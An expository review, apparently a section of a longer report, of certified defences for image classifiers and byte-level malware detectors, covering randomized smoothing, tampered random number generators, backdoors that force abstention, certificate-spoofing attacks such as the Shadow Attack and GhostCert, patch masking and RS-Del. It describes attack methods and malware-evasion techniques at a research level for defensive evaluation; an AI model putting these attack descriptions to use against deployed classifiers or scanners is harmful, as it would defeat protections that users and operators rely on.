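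In ordinary smoothing, the failure probability refers to the noise and holds for every image, including one an attacker has designed. In *RRISE*, it refers mainly to which image arrives, and it holds only if live images come from the same source as the calibration images. *RRISE* acknowledges that a change in the inputs may require recalibration. Attackers are a more serious problem because they deliberately look for unusual inputs. The surrogate is also deterministic, so if it overstates an image's radius, it will do so every time that image is submitted.

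The main results use a failure level of 25%, which would allow 250,000 failures a day in the service. Stricter levels need larger offsets. At 1%, the average offset is 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 0.66 on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class reduced version of ImageNet. A predicted share cannot exceed 1, so subtracting either offset leaves less than one half, and no image can get a certificate. On CIFAR-10 the offset is 0.40, which limits the radius to about 0.06.

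*RRISE* nevertheless lists the same certified accuracy for CIFAR-100, 33.91%, at every failure level. This figure probably measures accuracy before the offset, which would also weaken the paper's main claim that it comes within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing. The surrogate does save computation compared with taking 10,000 votes per image. These savings make up for the computation used in training after 50,000 to 100,000 images, which the service would process within a few hours.

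The Laplace-bridged smoothing of Lin and colleagues needs no surrogate training and is fast enough for small devices. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer often used in robots, it cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 91.8 to 2.8 seconds for a 110-layer network. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, it cut the time for a smaller network from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds. These times are still slow for a moving robot but would suit a device that checks an occasional photograph.

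The method treats most of the network as linear. It also assumes that the class scores follow a normal distribution under the noise, and that a simpler distribution can approximate the resulting class probabilities. α does not cover the error from any of these approximations.

Lin and colleagues' results, from base models trained without noise, suggest that the assumptions fail badly. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, real votes from one of these models gave a correct and certified answer for 8.4% of images, while the new method reported 85.4%. At radius 0.5 the figures were 0.8% and 81.1%. Because 100,000 real votes measure the true share very precisely, a good approximation should have given almost the same low figures. Lin and colleagues present the results as showing that training with noise is unnecessary, but the real votes do not support a certificate for most of these images.

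### A tampered random number generator

Even ordinary smoothing depends on noise that matches the theorem's assumptions. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tested what happens when an attacker controls the random number generator. They certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25, 10,000 votes and α = 0.001, first with a sound generator and then with altered ones.

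The attacks targeted PCG64, the default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work. PCG64 produces 64-bit random numbers, which NumPy converts into normally distributed noise. Eight bits determine the slice of the bell curve, one bit determines the sign, and the remaining 55 determine the position within the slice. In the most effective attack, the altered generator changed some sign bits to make positive noise more common than negative. The votes then came from a lopsided region around the image, but the software calculated a radius as if the region were symmetrical.

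In the strongest version, all the noise was positive. Among images that kept their predicted class, the certified radius more than doubled for 18% and grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2 for another 10%. The largest increase was 81-fold, but that image's original radius was at most about 0.01, because no radius can exceed 0.8 with 10,000 votes and this σ.

Dahiya and colleagues did not search for a counterexample inside each inflated radius, so they did not show that all of these certificates were false. As evidence of the danger, they cite the attacks by Cohen and colleagues on a smoothed ImageNet classifier, which found adversarial examples with probability 0.17 at 1.5 times the certified radius and 0.53 at twice that radius. If CIFAR-10 is similar, about half of the certificates with doubled radii would be false. A smaller α or more votes would not help, because extra votes only give a more precise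 estimate of the wrong quantity.

The altered generators were hard to notice, partly because they barely changed classification accuracy. Three of the 15 tests for random number generators published by the US standards agency NIST reliably exposed all the attacks when run on sequences of a million bits. But the recommended minimum length for those three tests is only 100 bits, and they began to detect the two subtlest attacks only above 100,000 bits. A separate test of whether 5,000 noise values followed a normal distribution caught all but one of the versions it was tried on, and the one it missed still more than doubled the radius for 4% of images.

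This attack is demanding because it requires altering the generator on the certifying machine, and an attacker with that access could often change the model or the reported radius directly. As a precedent, Dahiya and colleagues cite the backdoor that the US National Security Agency placed in a random number generator used for encryption. The attack is more plausible when a cloud provider or an outside library supplies the noise. A programming mistake could do similar damage. When the researchers replaced the normally distributed noise with uniform noise, 28% of the radii more than doubled, but accuracy fell so far that an operator would probably have noticed.

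Dahiya and colleagues recommend several tests of the final noise distribution on about 100,000 samples. They consider continuous testing impractical because the NIST tests alone take hours. A deployer could also recertify a small random sample of images with an independent generator and compare the vote counts. Large differences would expose a fault in either generator, but the comparison would miss a fault that both share.

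### Abstention and attacks that force it

A deployer also has to decide what to do when there is no certificate. In the experiment with 500 CIFAR-10 images, Dahiya and colleagues report 46 abstentions for the sound generator, or 9.2%. At that rate, the service would abstain on 92,000 images a day. If a person spent ten seconds on each, the work would take about 256 hours every day.

More votes help only in close cases. At α = 0.001, the leading class needs about 55% of the vote to get any certificate with 1,000 votes, and about 50.5% with 100,000. If the leading class's true share is below one half, the standard procedure will almost always abstain, even if that class is far ahead of the rest.

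Estimating the runner-up's share separately partly solves this last problem. The standard procedure groups all the classes other than the leading one together, but the software can instead divide α between an estimate for the leading class and one for the runner-up. If the leading class has 45% of the votes and the runner-up has 20%, this gives a radius of about 0.36σ where the standard procedure abstains. In one of Voráček's CIFAR-10 tests with σ = 1, the change raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61.

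Published results do not always include abstentions. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses smoothed classifiers to limit what a model's answers reveal about its inputs, counts abstentions when it measures certified radii, because leaving them out would overstate the guarantee. When it tests privacy attacks, it makes the classifier always return a label. Otherwise an attack might fail only because the classifier abstained, which happens more often on difficult tasks. A deployer reading a result for such a system needs to know which rule produced it.

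Abstention also gives attackers a new target. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) trained networks to lose their certificates whenever an input contained a hidden trigger. An attacker could plant this behaviour by supplying the finished model or by adding examples to its training data. Poisoning 1% of the data reduced the share of certified inputs by up to 95 percentage points. Tests before release would not reveal the problem, because the test images do not contain the trigger.

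None of this produces a false certificate, but it sends most queries to the fallback, which may be a person, a slower program or a refusal to answer. If the fallback is too slow, users lose the service. If it returns the uncertified answer, the attacker has bypassed the certificate. Lorenz and colleagues attacked verifiers that calculate bounds on a network's outputs, so their results do not measure how easily the same training would work against randomized smoothing.

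For smoothing, the certified radius limits what an attacker without access to the training can do to someone else's image. Apart from sampling error, changing an image by some distance reduces its radius by at most that distance. Suppose the service requires a radius of 0.76, enough to cover the rounding differences in the previous section. To make the service abstain, an attacker would have to change the picture with radius 1.145 by at least 0.385, which is easy for someone who can alter the picture freely.

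Attackers can also send images that have no clear class, and no certificate prevents that. With early stopping, images close to the required vote share take the most votes to decide, so an attacker who sends many of them can use up the computing time that early stopping was meant to save. The service therefore needs a maximum number of votes per image, a limit on queries from each user, and a fallback that can handle far more than the usual 9% of images.

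## Attacked images that receive valid certificates

An attacker who wants a service to act on a wrong answer must also get that answer certified. If the altered picture is near the decision boundary, the votes split and the service abstains. In certificate spoofing, the attacker moves the picture far enough into the region of a wrong class that the service returns that class with a certificate.

The certificate in such a case is valid. Suppose the service receives an attacked picture x′ and certifies it with radius r′. Every picture within r′ of x′ then gets the same class as x′. The original picture x got a different class, so it must be farther than r′ from x′, and the certificate does not cover changes that large.

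If the original picture x had a certified radius r and the attacked picture has a certified radius r′, the attacker had to move the picture by at least r + r′. After a shorter move, the two certified regions would overlap, and the classifier would have to assign two classes to any picture in the overlap. For a smoothed classifier, this holds unless random sampling produced a false certificate for one of the two pictures, which happens with probability at most 2α. Certificates therefore force the attacker to make a change of some minimum size, but this protects people only if they would notice the change.

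### The Shadow Attack

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, to their knowledge the first attack to target the certificate as well as the class. A gradual change in brightness across a picture can have a large ℓ2 length because it affects so many pixels, yet people may take it for a shadow. The attack therefore looks for changes that are smooth and leave the colour balance mostly alone. It also tries to make the classifier give many noisy copies of the picture the same wrong class, because the certified radius depends on how consistently they are classified. In one example, a smoothed ImageNet classifier labels an attacked image of a black swan as a hook and issues a large certificate.

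The table gives the average certified radii that Ghiasi and colleagues measured for smoothed classifiers.

| Pictures | Noise level σ | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

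On CIFAR-10, attacked images had larger radii than unaltered ones at every noise level. Ghiasi and colleagues describe this as the general result, but on ImageNet the attacked images had clearly smaller radii at the two higher noise levels. One reason may be that the attack tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes for each ImageNet image, to save computation.

Spoofing also works against deterministic certificates, so it does not depend on random sampling. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained with CROWN-IBP, a method based on interval bounds. For ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, about 33% of attacked images received a certificate for a wrong class, while only 28% to 29% of unaltered images received one for the right class. The results for 2/255 are harder to use because the paper's table implies a success rate of 46% to 50%, but its text gives roughly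 15%.

### GhostCert

The Shadow Attack makes large changes to images. In two of its ImageNet examples, their ℓ2 length is about 13, which is equivalent to changing every colour value by almost nine grey levels. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) asked whether much smaller changes could also produce a certificate for a wrong class. Their attack, GhostCert, alters only the parts of a picture that most influence the classifier, and follows the outlines of objects to make the edges of the altered areas less noticeable.

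They tested it on ImageNet against three defences:

- ordinary randomized smoothing of a single network
- smoothing of an ensemble of three networks, trained to give consistent answers under noise
- DensePure, which puts a diffusion model in front of a large classifier to remove the noise.

For each defence and noise level, Vo and colleagues chose 100 pictures that the system classified correctly and certified. They limited the length of the change to 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 and assumed that the attacker knew the model and the noise level. The attacker chooses the wrong class in advance in a targeted attack, but accepts any wrong class in an untargeted one.

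Against the ensemble with σ = 0.25, untargeted GhostCert attacks succeeded on nearly 100% of images, while the Shadow Attack levelled off at about 40%. Targeted GhostCert attacks succeeded on over 80%, compared with just over 20% for the Shadow Attack. Against DensePure, GhostCert's untargeted success ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the size of the change to the image. Vo and colleagues still consider DensePure the most effective of the three defences.

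The targeted results are better evidence of spoofing, because a targeted attack counts as successful only if the system certifies the class that the attacker chose. The extended version of *Certified but Fooled!* (2025) counts an untargeted attack as successful whenever the system does not certify the picture with its original class, which would include abstentions. The single network at σ = 0.5, for example, abstained on 84% of pictures under targeted attacks of length 2.

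More noise makes targeted attacks much harder. In a test on 20 pictures, GhostCert attacked the ensemble at σ = 0.5. No targeted attack succeeded with changes of length 2, but 30% succeeded with changes of length 10. So an attacker who needs a particular wrong answer may have to make a large change or try many pictures.

In two of the published examples, the original images had certified radii of 0.40 and 0.58. After GhostCert changes of length 4 and 6, the system certified both for a wrong class with radius 1.23, so anyone who took the radius as a measure of confidence would have trusted the wrong answers more than the right ones. With the extended version's settings of 1,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, 1.23 is the largest radius that smoothing can certify at σ = 0.5. If the examples used that noise level, as the repeated value suggests, the classifier assigned every noisy copy to the wrong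 class.

The smallest changes consistent with the certificates in these examples were 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63 and 0.58 + 1.23 = 1.81. Spread evenly over an ImageNet image, either change would alter each colour value by little more than one grey level. GhostCert's changes were two to four times as large as these minimums, so smaller changes may also work.

### Whether people can see the change

Vo and colleagues call their changes imperceptible. A change of length 4 spread evenly over the whole picture is about 2.6 grey levels per value, but GhostCert concentrates the change in selected areas. If those areas cover a quarter of the picture, the typical change there is about 5.3 levels, which would be hard to see in fur or grass. A change of length 10 in the same areas would be about 13 levels, which people might well notice in a clear sky.

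The user study doesn't settle the question. Vo and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to choose the more natural image from pairs of successful attack images, one from GhostCert and one from the Shadow Attack. On average, 74% chose GhostCert for changes of length 2, 69% for length 4, and between 58% and 62% for larger changes. According to the extended version, the study had nearly 50 valid participants.

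These percentages show that GhostCert images look more natural than Shadow Attack images, but not that the changes are invisible. A participant could prefer the GhostCert image in every pair and still see that it had been altered. A test of invisibility would mix attacked and original images and ask people which ones had been altered. The changes are small, so many people would probably miss some of these attacks, especially without the original for comparison, but nobody has measured how many.

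In many services no person looks at the pictures, so it matters little whether a person would notice the attack. A content filter that processes a million uploads a day can receive a visibly odd picture and still act on the certified label.

### Clean and attacked inputs with the same certificate

Cullen and colleagues turn this problem into a general objection in their position paper, presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in July 2025. Their first theorem concerns what they call detection without distinction, meaning that a certificate does not show whether an input is clean or attacked.

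A verifier works from the model and the picture it receives. The same picture could have come straight from a camera or from an attacker who altered another picture. The verifier would issue the same certificate in both cases, so the certificate alone cannot prove which occurred.

Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that always returns the same class. If three quarters of the test pictures belong to that class, its certified accuracy is 75% at every radius. This is a good argument against treating certificates as evidence of correctness, but it does not show that a successfully attacked image can receive a valid certificate, because no attack on such a classifier can succeed.

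Their practical worry is that certificates may become security theatre, making people feel safe without making them safer. The research literature gives this some support. Even Ghiasi and colleagues, whose paper is a warning about certificates, introduce certified classifiers as offering "a rigorous guarantee that the input is not adversarially manipulated". The guarantee covers only manipulations smaller than the certified radius, and a user who reads such a sentence on a product page is unlikely to realise this. However, certified defences are not widely adopted, as Mangal and colleagues acknowledge, so there is little experience with real users.

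### When the attacker's changes have a known limit

The objection is much weaker if the attacker can change a picture only by a limited amount. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) uses this assumption to turn certificates into a detector. If no attacker can make a change larger than ε, and the service accepts only pictures with a certified radius of at least ε, the detector flags every attack that changes the class. It also flags some harmless pictures.

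Even then, the certificate does not show that a picture is clean, because an attacker may have altered it without changing the class. But a deployer usually cares whether an attack changed the answer, and the certificate rules out such a change. Cullen and colleagues accept this guarantee, so the dispute is about whether a deployer can justify the limit.

GhostCert makes such a limit hard to justify for pictures from the public. Its changes to images had lengths of up to 10, while the largest radius that smoothing can certify with 1,000 noisy copies is 0.62 at σ = 0.25 and 2.46 at σ = 1. The limit is easier to justify for changes that the deployer's own software makes, such as rounding.

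The spoofing results are consistent with Mangal and colleagues' defence of norms as a minimum requirement, since a model that fails under tiny changes will not withstand larger ones. But they show that meeting this requirement is far from enough.

### What a missing certificate says

The Shadow Attack results are mixed on whether attacked images usually fail to get a certificate. Cullen and colleagues' view that a deployer can act only on a missing certificate would be good advice if they usually did.

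A service that uses the classifiers with σ = 0.5 might require a radius of at least 0.5. Ghiasi and colleagues report the average and spread of the radii, so one can estimate how many pictures the service would reject by assuming that the radii follow a normal distribution. On CIFAR-10, it would reject about 55% of unaltered pictures and 14% of attacked ones, so a rejected picture would be more likely to be clean than an accepted one. On ImageNet, it would reject about 31% of unaltered pictures and 73% of attacked ones, so the rule would help. If an attacker can obtain a unanimous vote for the wrong class, as GhostCert apparently did in the two examples, the attacked picture would pass any threshold that a clean picture could pass.

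A missing certificate is therefore an unreliable sign of an attack when attackers can make large changes. Sending a picture without a certificate to a person may still be sensible, because the software could not show that its answer was stable. The reviewer should not assume that someone tampered with the picture, or that accepted pictures are safe. If the deployer controls both the camera and the connection, a digital signature on each picture is a better way to detect tampering, because it exposes any later alteration, whatever its size.

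The Shadow Attack results are also evidence against using radii to rank inputs by risk. On CIFAR-10, attacked images had larger radii on average than clean ones, so a service that sent the images with the smallest radii to its reviewers would tend to miss the attacks. Ranking might still help with accidental noise, which isn't designed to produce a large radius.

### Attacks that use the radius as a guide

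A certificate can also help an attacker find a smaller change. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called the Certification Aware Attack. While the picture still has its original class, no change within its certified radius can succeed, so the attack skips that distance instead of searching it. Once the class has changed, the wrongly classified picture has its own certified region. The attacker can make the change smaller by moving back towards the original within that region, where the wrong class is guaranteed to remain.

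Cullen, Liu and colleagues report that the method finds the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduces the median length of the change by more than 10%. The table compares the method with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that improves a change step by step. All figures except the success rates cover successful attacks only. The last two columns show how far the median change exceeded the certified radius of the original picture.

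| Pictures and noise level | Success, new attack | Success, PGD | Median length, new attack | Median length, PGD | Excess over radius, new attack | Excess over radius, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 56% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 96% | 99% | 1.26 | 1.46 | 56% | 77% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 | 127% | 211% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 52% | 91% | 1.43 | 3.42 | 157% | 188% |

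The CIFAR-10 results are convincing because the two attacks succeeded about equally often and the new one needed smaller changes. The ImageNet comparison is weaker because PGD succeeded on many more images, and some of these were probably hard cases that increased the median size of its changes. The new attack was much faster on ImageNet, with a median time of about 4.5 seconds at σ = 0.5, compared with 51 seconds for PGD.

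Developers can use the same attack to test how tight their certificates are. The size of a successful change is an upper limit on the true robust distance. For the median attacked CIFAR-10 image, this limit is about 1.56 times the certified radius. On ImageNet it is 2.3 to 2.6 times the radius, so either the true robust distance is well above the certified radius or a better attack could still find smaller changes.

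### Whether to hide the radii

Cullen, Liu and colleagues recommend that deployers keep certificates and vote shares strictly confidential. The later position paper proposes giving radii only to trusted users. Hiding the radius achieves little if the service still reports vote shares, because anyone who knows σ can calculate the radius from them. A rough guess at σ may be enough. In an appendix to *Et Tu Certifications*, the attack still found smaller changes in some settings when the attacker overestimated σ by 50%.

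Hiding the radii doesn't stop an attacker who has a copy of the model from computing them. For smoothed classifiers, Cullen, Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows σ and can calculate how small changes to the picture affect the votes. Their experiments show that radii are useful to such an attacker, but don't measure how much harder an attack becomes when a public service hides them. The researchers leave that question to future work and accept that a determined attacker could train a substitute model.

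Withholding the radius should still help somewhat against an attacker who can only send queries. If the service returns the exact radius, the attacker can try a small alteration and keep it if the radius shrinks. Most small alterations don't change the output when the service returns only a class. Abstentions also give the attacker some information, since they show that the vote was close.

A stronger argument for hiding individual radii from ordinary users is that they might misunderstand them. In the GhostCert examples, a user would have seen a radius of 0.40 beside a correct label and 1.23 beside a wrong one. Few people would guess that the larger radius was no reason to prefer the second label.

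Auditors and customers still need some of this information. A deployer can publish the certified accuracy on a test set, with the norm, the radius and α, without revealing anything about the vote on a particular user's picture. For a live picture, the service can report whether the certified radius reached a fixed minimum, which reveals much less than the exact radius, and keep the exact radius in internal logs. The message to the user should say that changes to the received picture smaller than this minimum would not alter the label, but that the label may be wrong and someone may already have made a larger change.

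## Certificates against image patches and inserted bytes

The certificates in the previous sections cover only changes up to a certain overall size, and few attackers have any reason to stay within that limit. Other certificates cover the kinds of changes attackers make in practice. For example, an attacker might put a sticker on an object, which alters only a small part of the camera's picture but can alter it by any amount, or disguise a malicious program by inserting, deleting or replacing some of its bytes.

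A sticker changes an image by far more than randomized smoothing can certify. A square patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers 2% of an ImageNet picture and contains 3,072 colour values. Changing every value by its full range produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 55, while the largest radius in the earlier ImageNet table is 3.

### Covering a patch whose position is unknown

In 2017, Brown and colleagues showed that an attacker can make a classifier misread an object by attaching a printed patch to it. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) present *PatchCleanser*, a defence that works with any image classifier. They assume the attacker controls every pixel inside one square, can place the square anywhere, and knows everything about the defence. The deployer only needs to know the square's maximum size.

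PatchCleanser tries to hide the patch behind a blank mask. It doesn't know where the patch is, so it tries masks all over the picture. For a 32-pixel patch it uses 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels in a six-by-six grid. Neighbouring masks start at most 33 pixels apart, so at least one mask covers the whole patch wherever it lies. The software then takes these steps:

1. It runs the classifier once with each mask. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer.
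2. If they disagree, it notes the most common answer and picks out the masks that gave a different one.
3. It takes each of these dissenting masks in turn and adds every one of the 36 masks as a second mask. If all the two-mask answers match the answer that the dissenting mask gave alone, it returns that answer.
4. If no dissenting mask passes this test, it returns the most common answer from the first round.

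Suppose a photograph of a dog carries a patch that makes the classifier label it "cat". Most masks leave the patch visible, so "cat" is the most common label. The mask that covers the patch gives "dog", and adding a second mask doesn't change this because the patch is already hidden. Another mask might cover half the patch and give "fox". Adding the mask that covers the whole patch changes "fox" to "dog", so the software rejects "fox".

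### Why agreement under all pairs proves the label

To certify a clean test picture, the developer runs the classifier with every pair of masks. This takes 666 runs, 630 with two different masks and 36 with the same mask used twice. If the classifier gives the correct label every time, PatchCleanser will return the correct label for every patched version of that picture.

To see why, let M be a mask that covers the attacker's patch. With M in place, the patched picture and the clean picture are identical. The classifier therefore gives the correct label for every pair that includes M, and each of the three ways to return a wrong label fails:

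- The first round cannot agree on a wrong label, because M gives the correct one.
- A dissenting mask with a wrong answer cannot pass the second round, because adding M gives the correct label.
- The software cannot fall back on a wrong majority. If the majority is wrong, M is one of the dissenting masks, and it passes the second round.

This certificate needs no confidence level because the developer checks all 666 cases instead of a random sample. It holds whatever the patch contains, because the proof only uses pictures in which a mask has removed the patch.

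### Accuracy and computation

With a vision transformer, a common type of large image classifier, PatchCleanser correctly labels 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet pictures, compared with 84.8% without the defence. Its certified accuracy is 62.1% against a patch that covers 2% of the pixels. The best earlier defence that Xiang and colleagues compared had a certified accuracy of 26.0% and correctly labelled 54.6% of unaltered pictures.

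Masking lowers ordinary accuracy by less than one point, while smoothing lowers it by eleven points on ImageNet. Masking also raises the average time per picture from 17 to 672 milliseconds, because the classifier usually has to run 36 times on an unaltered picture and up to 666 times on one where the masks disagree. With only four masks the average falls to 79 milliseconds, but each mask must be larger, and certified accuracy drops to 44.3%.

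### Larger patches, other shapes and a second sticker

The table shows how certified accuracy on ImageNet depends on what the attacker can do. Xiang and colleagues chose the masks for each row to suit that row's attacker.

| Attacker's patch | Share of pixels | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One square, 22 pixels wide | 1% | 66.4% |
| One square, 32 pixels wide | 2% | 62.1% |
| One square, 39 pixels wide | 3% | 59.0% |
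| One square, 64 pixels wide | 8% | 46.1% |
| One square, 112 pixels wide | 25% | 20.5% |
| One rectangle of any proportions | up to 1% | 49.8% |
| Two squares | 1% each | 45.8% |

The last two rows come from only 500 pictures, so they could be off by about four points.

If the real patch is larger than the deployer assumed, there may be no mask that covers it, and the guarantee no longer applies. Deployers can reduce this risk by assuming a larger patch than they expect. Fewer inputs then receive certificates, but ordinary accuracy changes little, staying above 80% even with masks for a patch 112 pixels wide.

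Two stickers are harder to defend against than one because the software has to use two masks wherever it used one, and the certificate has to hold for every combination of four masks. With 36 masks to choose from, there are 82,251 such combinations. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither of the two existing defences tested could certify any picture against two patches 48 pixels wide, each covering about 4.6% of the picture.

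Certificates can cover larger patches if they guarantee less. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) presents a method that certifies that the true class stays among the model's k highest-ranked classes. The method still certifies between 29.9% and 57.3% of samples when the patch is 96 pixels wide. This guarantee might be enough for a photo search that shows several results, but not for a vehicle that must act on one.

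### Pictures that already carry a patch

These figures come from clean test images with known labels. Xiang and colleagues say they do not aim to guarantee the answer for individual images after deployment.

A live system could still run the 666 checks on each picture it receives and compare the results with the classifier's answer for the unmasked picture. If all of them match, the original picture would have had the same label, provided it differs from the received picture by at most one patch.

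However, Zhou and colleagues prove that this check fails when an attack changes the classifier's answer on a picture that was certifiable before the attack. The mask that covers the patch restores the original answer, which differs from the classifier's answer on the unmasked picture. PatchCleanser therefore returns the right label for such a picture but cannot certify it.

Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with patches 32 pixels wide, and the undefended classifier got all of them wrong. PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, labelled 62.2% correctly but certified none, while their own method, MRCert, which uses up to four masks, labelled 49.0% correctly and certified 24.8%, so a deployer has to choose between more correct answers and knowing which answers are safe to act on.

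The 24.8% figure applies to one attack. For 15.6% of clean ImageNet pictures, MRCert guarantees both the right label and a certificate after any single-patch attack of this size. Checking ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per picture.

As with ℓ2 certificates, a certified label can still be wrong if the system would have mislabelled the original picture anyway.

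### A higher figure without a full proof

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet for a 2% patch, with 84.5% accuracy on unaltered pictures. This would be a large advance if the bound were valid, since the best earlier result the paper lists for a vision transformer is 64.9%, from a classifier trained on suitably masked pictures.

CertMask uses a single round of masks, arranged so that six of them cover any possible patch. If the classifier's answers on the masked images disagree and one class has exactly six votes, the software returns that class. Otherwise it returns the most common answer. Lyu and colleagues prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that this voting rule withstands an attacker who knows it.

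The CertMask proofs do not rule out a patch that leaves the classifier correct on seven masked pictures and makes it give the same wrong answer on all the others. No class would then have exactly six votes, and the wrong answer would win. CertMask's 75.5% is also close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for Minority Reports, an older single-round method that detects a patch but does not recover the correct label. The 75.5% may therefore show only how often an attack would be detectable.

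Lyu and colleagues' own formula gives 1,176 masks for the single-round setting that handles a 2% patch, more than the 666 runs PatchCleanser needs at worst. They nevertheless describe the single round as greatly reducing computation.

Detection alone is much easier to certify. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) finds that its method can certify almost all correctly classified pictures against patches covering about 2% of the picture. If such a patch changes the answer for one of these pictures, it always triggers a warning. This suits a system that can call in a person. In a driverless vehicle, an attacker could use a patch to trigger warnings and leave the system without an answer. Xiang and colleagues designed PatchCleanser to always return a label for this reason.

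### Stickers on traffic signs

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCleanser on photographs of German road signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. On a sign 60 centimetres wide that fills the frame, a patch that size would be a sticker about nine centimetres across.

With a normally trained classifier, certified accuracy was only 4.8%. The meaning of a road sign often depends on a small symbol in the middle, and one mask can hide it. Without the digits, speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. With a smaller network, none of the 651 speed-limit pictures received a certificate.

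Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifier on images covered by random pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, with extra masks near the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0%. They do not report how many speed-limit signs the retrained classifier certifies, although those signs caused much of the original problem.

The improvement comes with more errors on unaltered signs. The normally trained classifier without any defence misreads 0.8% of them, while the retrained one with PatchCleanser misreads 6.3%, about eight times as many. A car could combine classifications of the same sign across many frames, but few manufacturers would accept this increase in errors to guard against a rare attack.

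These experiments used only digital patches, and Saxena and colleagues leave physical stickers to future work. The other patch defences described here also have no reported field trials, product use or tests on printed patches.

In one respect, a patch certificate should pass a physical test more easily than other certificates. Its proof allows any content inside the square, so the print's colours and the angle of the light on the sticker do not matter. But the sticker must not affect any pixel outside the square. A bright sticker could change the camera's automatic exposure, and image compression can spread the sticker's effects to neighbouring pixels. A deployer would have to test for both.

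The certified region is large enough to be useful against a single small sticker, but an attacker can easily add another. The best-known physical attack on a road sign, published by Eykholt and colleagues in 2018, used several separate black and white stickers on a stop sign, so a certificate for one small square does not cover it.

### Counting edits to a program file

Some malware detectors are neural networks that read a program file as a sequence of bytes, without running it. Norms are a poor measure of changes to these files, because inserting one byte at the start shifts every later byte by one place, and a position-by-position comparison would then find changes almost everywhere.

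Edit distance handles inserted bytes better. It is the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one file into another. Inserting a byte at the start gives an edit distance of 1, however long the file is. A certificate of radius 128 covers up to 128 such edits, anywhere in the file.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) adapts randomized smoothing to produce certificates against inserted bytes. For each vote, it randomly deletes each byte with high probability, such as 99.5%, instead of adding noise, then runs the detector on the remaining bytes.

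Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes. The random deletion removes all of them with probability 0.995ʳ, and what remains is then the same as if the attacker had done nothing. The attack can therefore take away at most a share 1 − 0.995ʳ of the votes. If the original answer had a share μ, it keeps its majority as long as

μ − (1 − 0.995ʳ) ≥ 1/2.

If the vote is unanimous, r can be as large as 138. Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for any mix of replacements, insertions and deletions, even though the software only makes deletions.

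In practice, μ is a lower bound estimated from 4,000 votes, so these certificates hold only at a chosen confidence level. Huang and colleagues set α to 0.05, which gives 95% confidence, but when the vote is unanimous, lowering α to 10⁻⁹ reduces the certified radius only from 137 to 136 bytes.

### Certified accuracy at 128 bytes

Huang and colleagues applied the method to MalConv, a widely studied neural network for detecting malware. On Windows programs from public sources, certified accuracy was 91% at 128 bytes. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 98.9% to 96.5%.

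The median certified radius was 137 bytes, the radius a unanimous vote gives at this setting, so better training could hardly increase it. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes raises the median radius to 688, but accuracy on unaltered files drops to 83.7%.

A second collection, of files submitted to the scanning service VirusTotal, was harder to classify. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9% even at 99% deletion, which gives a median radius of only 68 bytes. Huang and colleagues do not report the 128-byte setting for these files, so the 91% may be too optimistic for a working detector.

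Certification is also slow. At a deletion rate of 95%, certifying 13,904 files took 65 hours, or about 17 seconds each, compared with five minutes for the whole set without smoothing. The software was not optimised, and a scanner could reserve certification for suspicious files.

### How many bytes attackers change

The table lists five published methods for evading malware detectors. Huang and colleagues measured how many edits each method made and how often it made a malicious file pass as harmless. They did not limit the number of edits for the methods in the last three rows. The figures for moving code and filling unused space are for an attacker who knows the detector's internals.

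| What the attack changes | Median edit distance | Success, undefended detector | Success, smoothed detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields in the file header | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% |
| An old header that Windows no longer uses | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Position of blocks of code | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| Unused space in the file | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% |
| Content copied from harmless programs | 2.1 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% |

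A radius of 128 bytes covers the typical edits of the first two attacks, but these attacks almost never evade the undefended detector. The attacks that do evade it change more than a hundred times as many bytes, so the certificate gives no guarantee against them.
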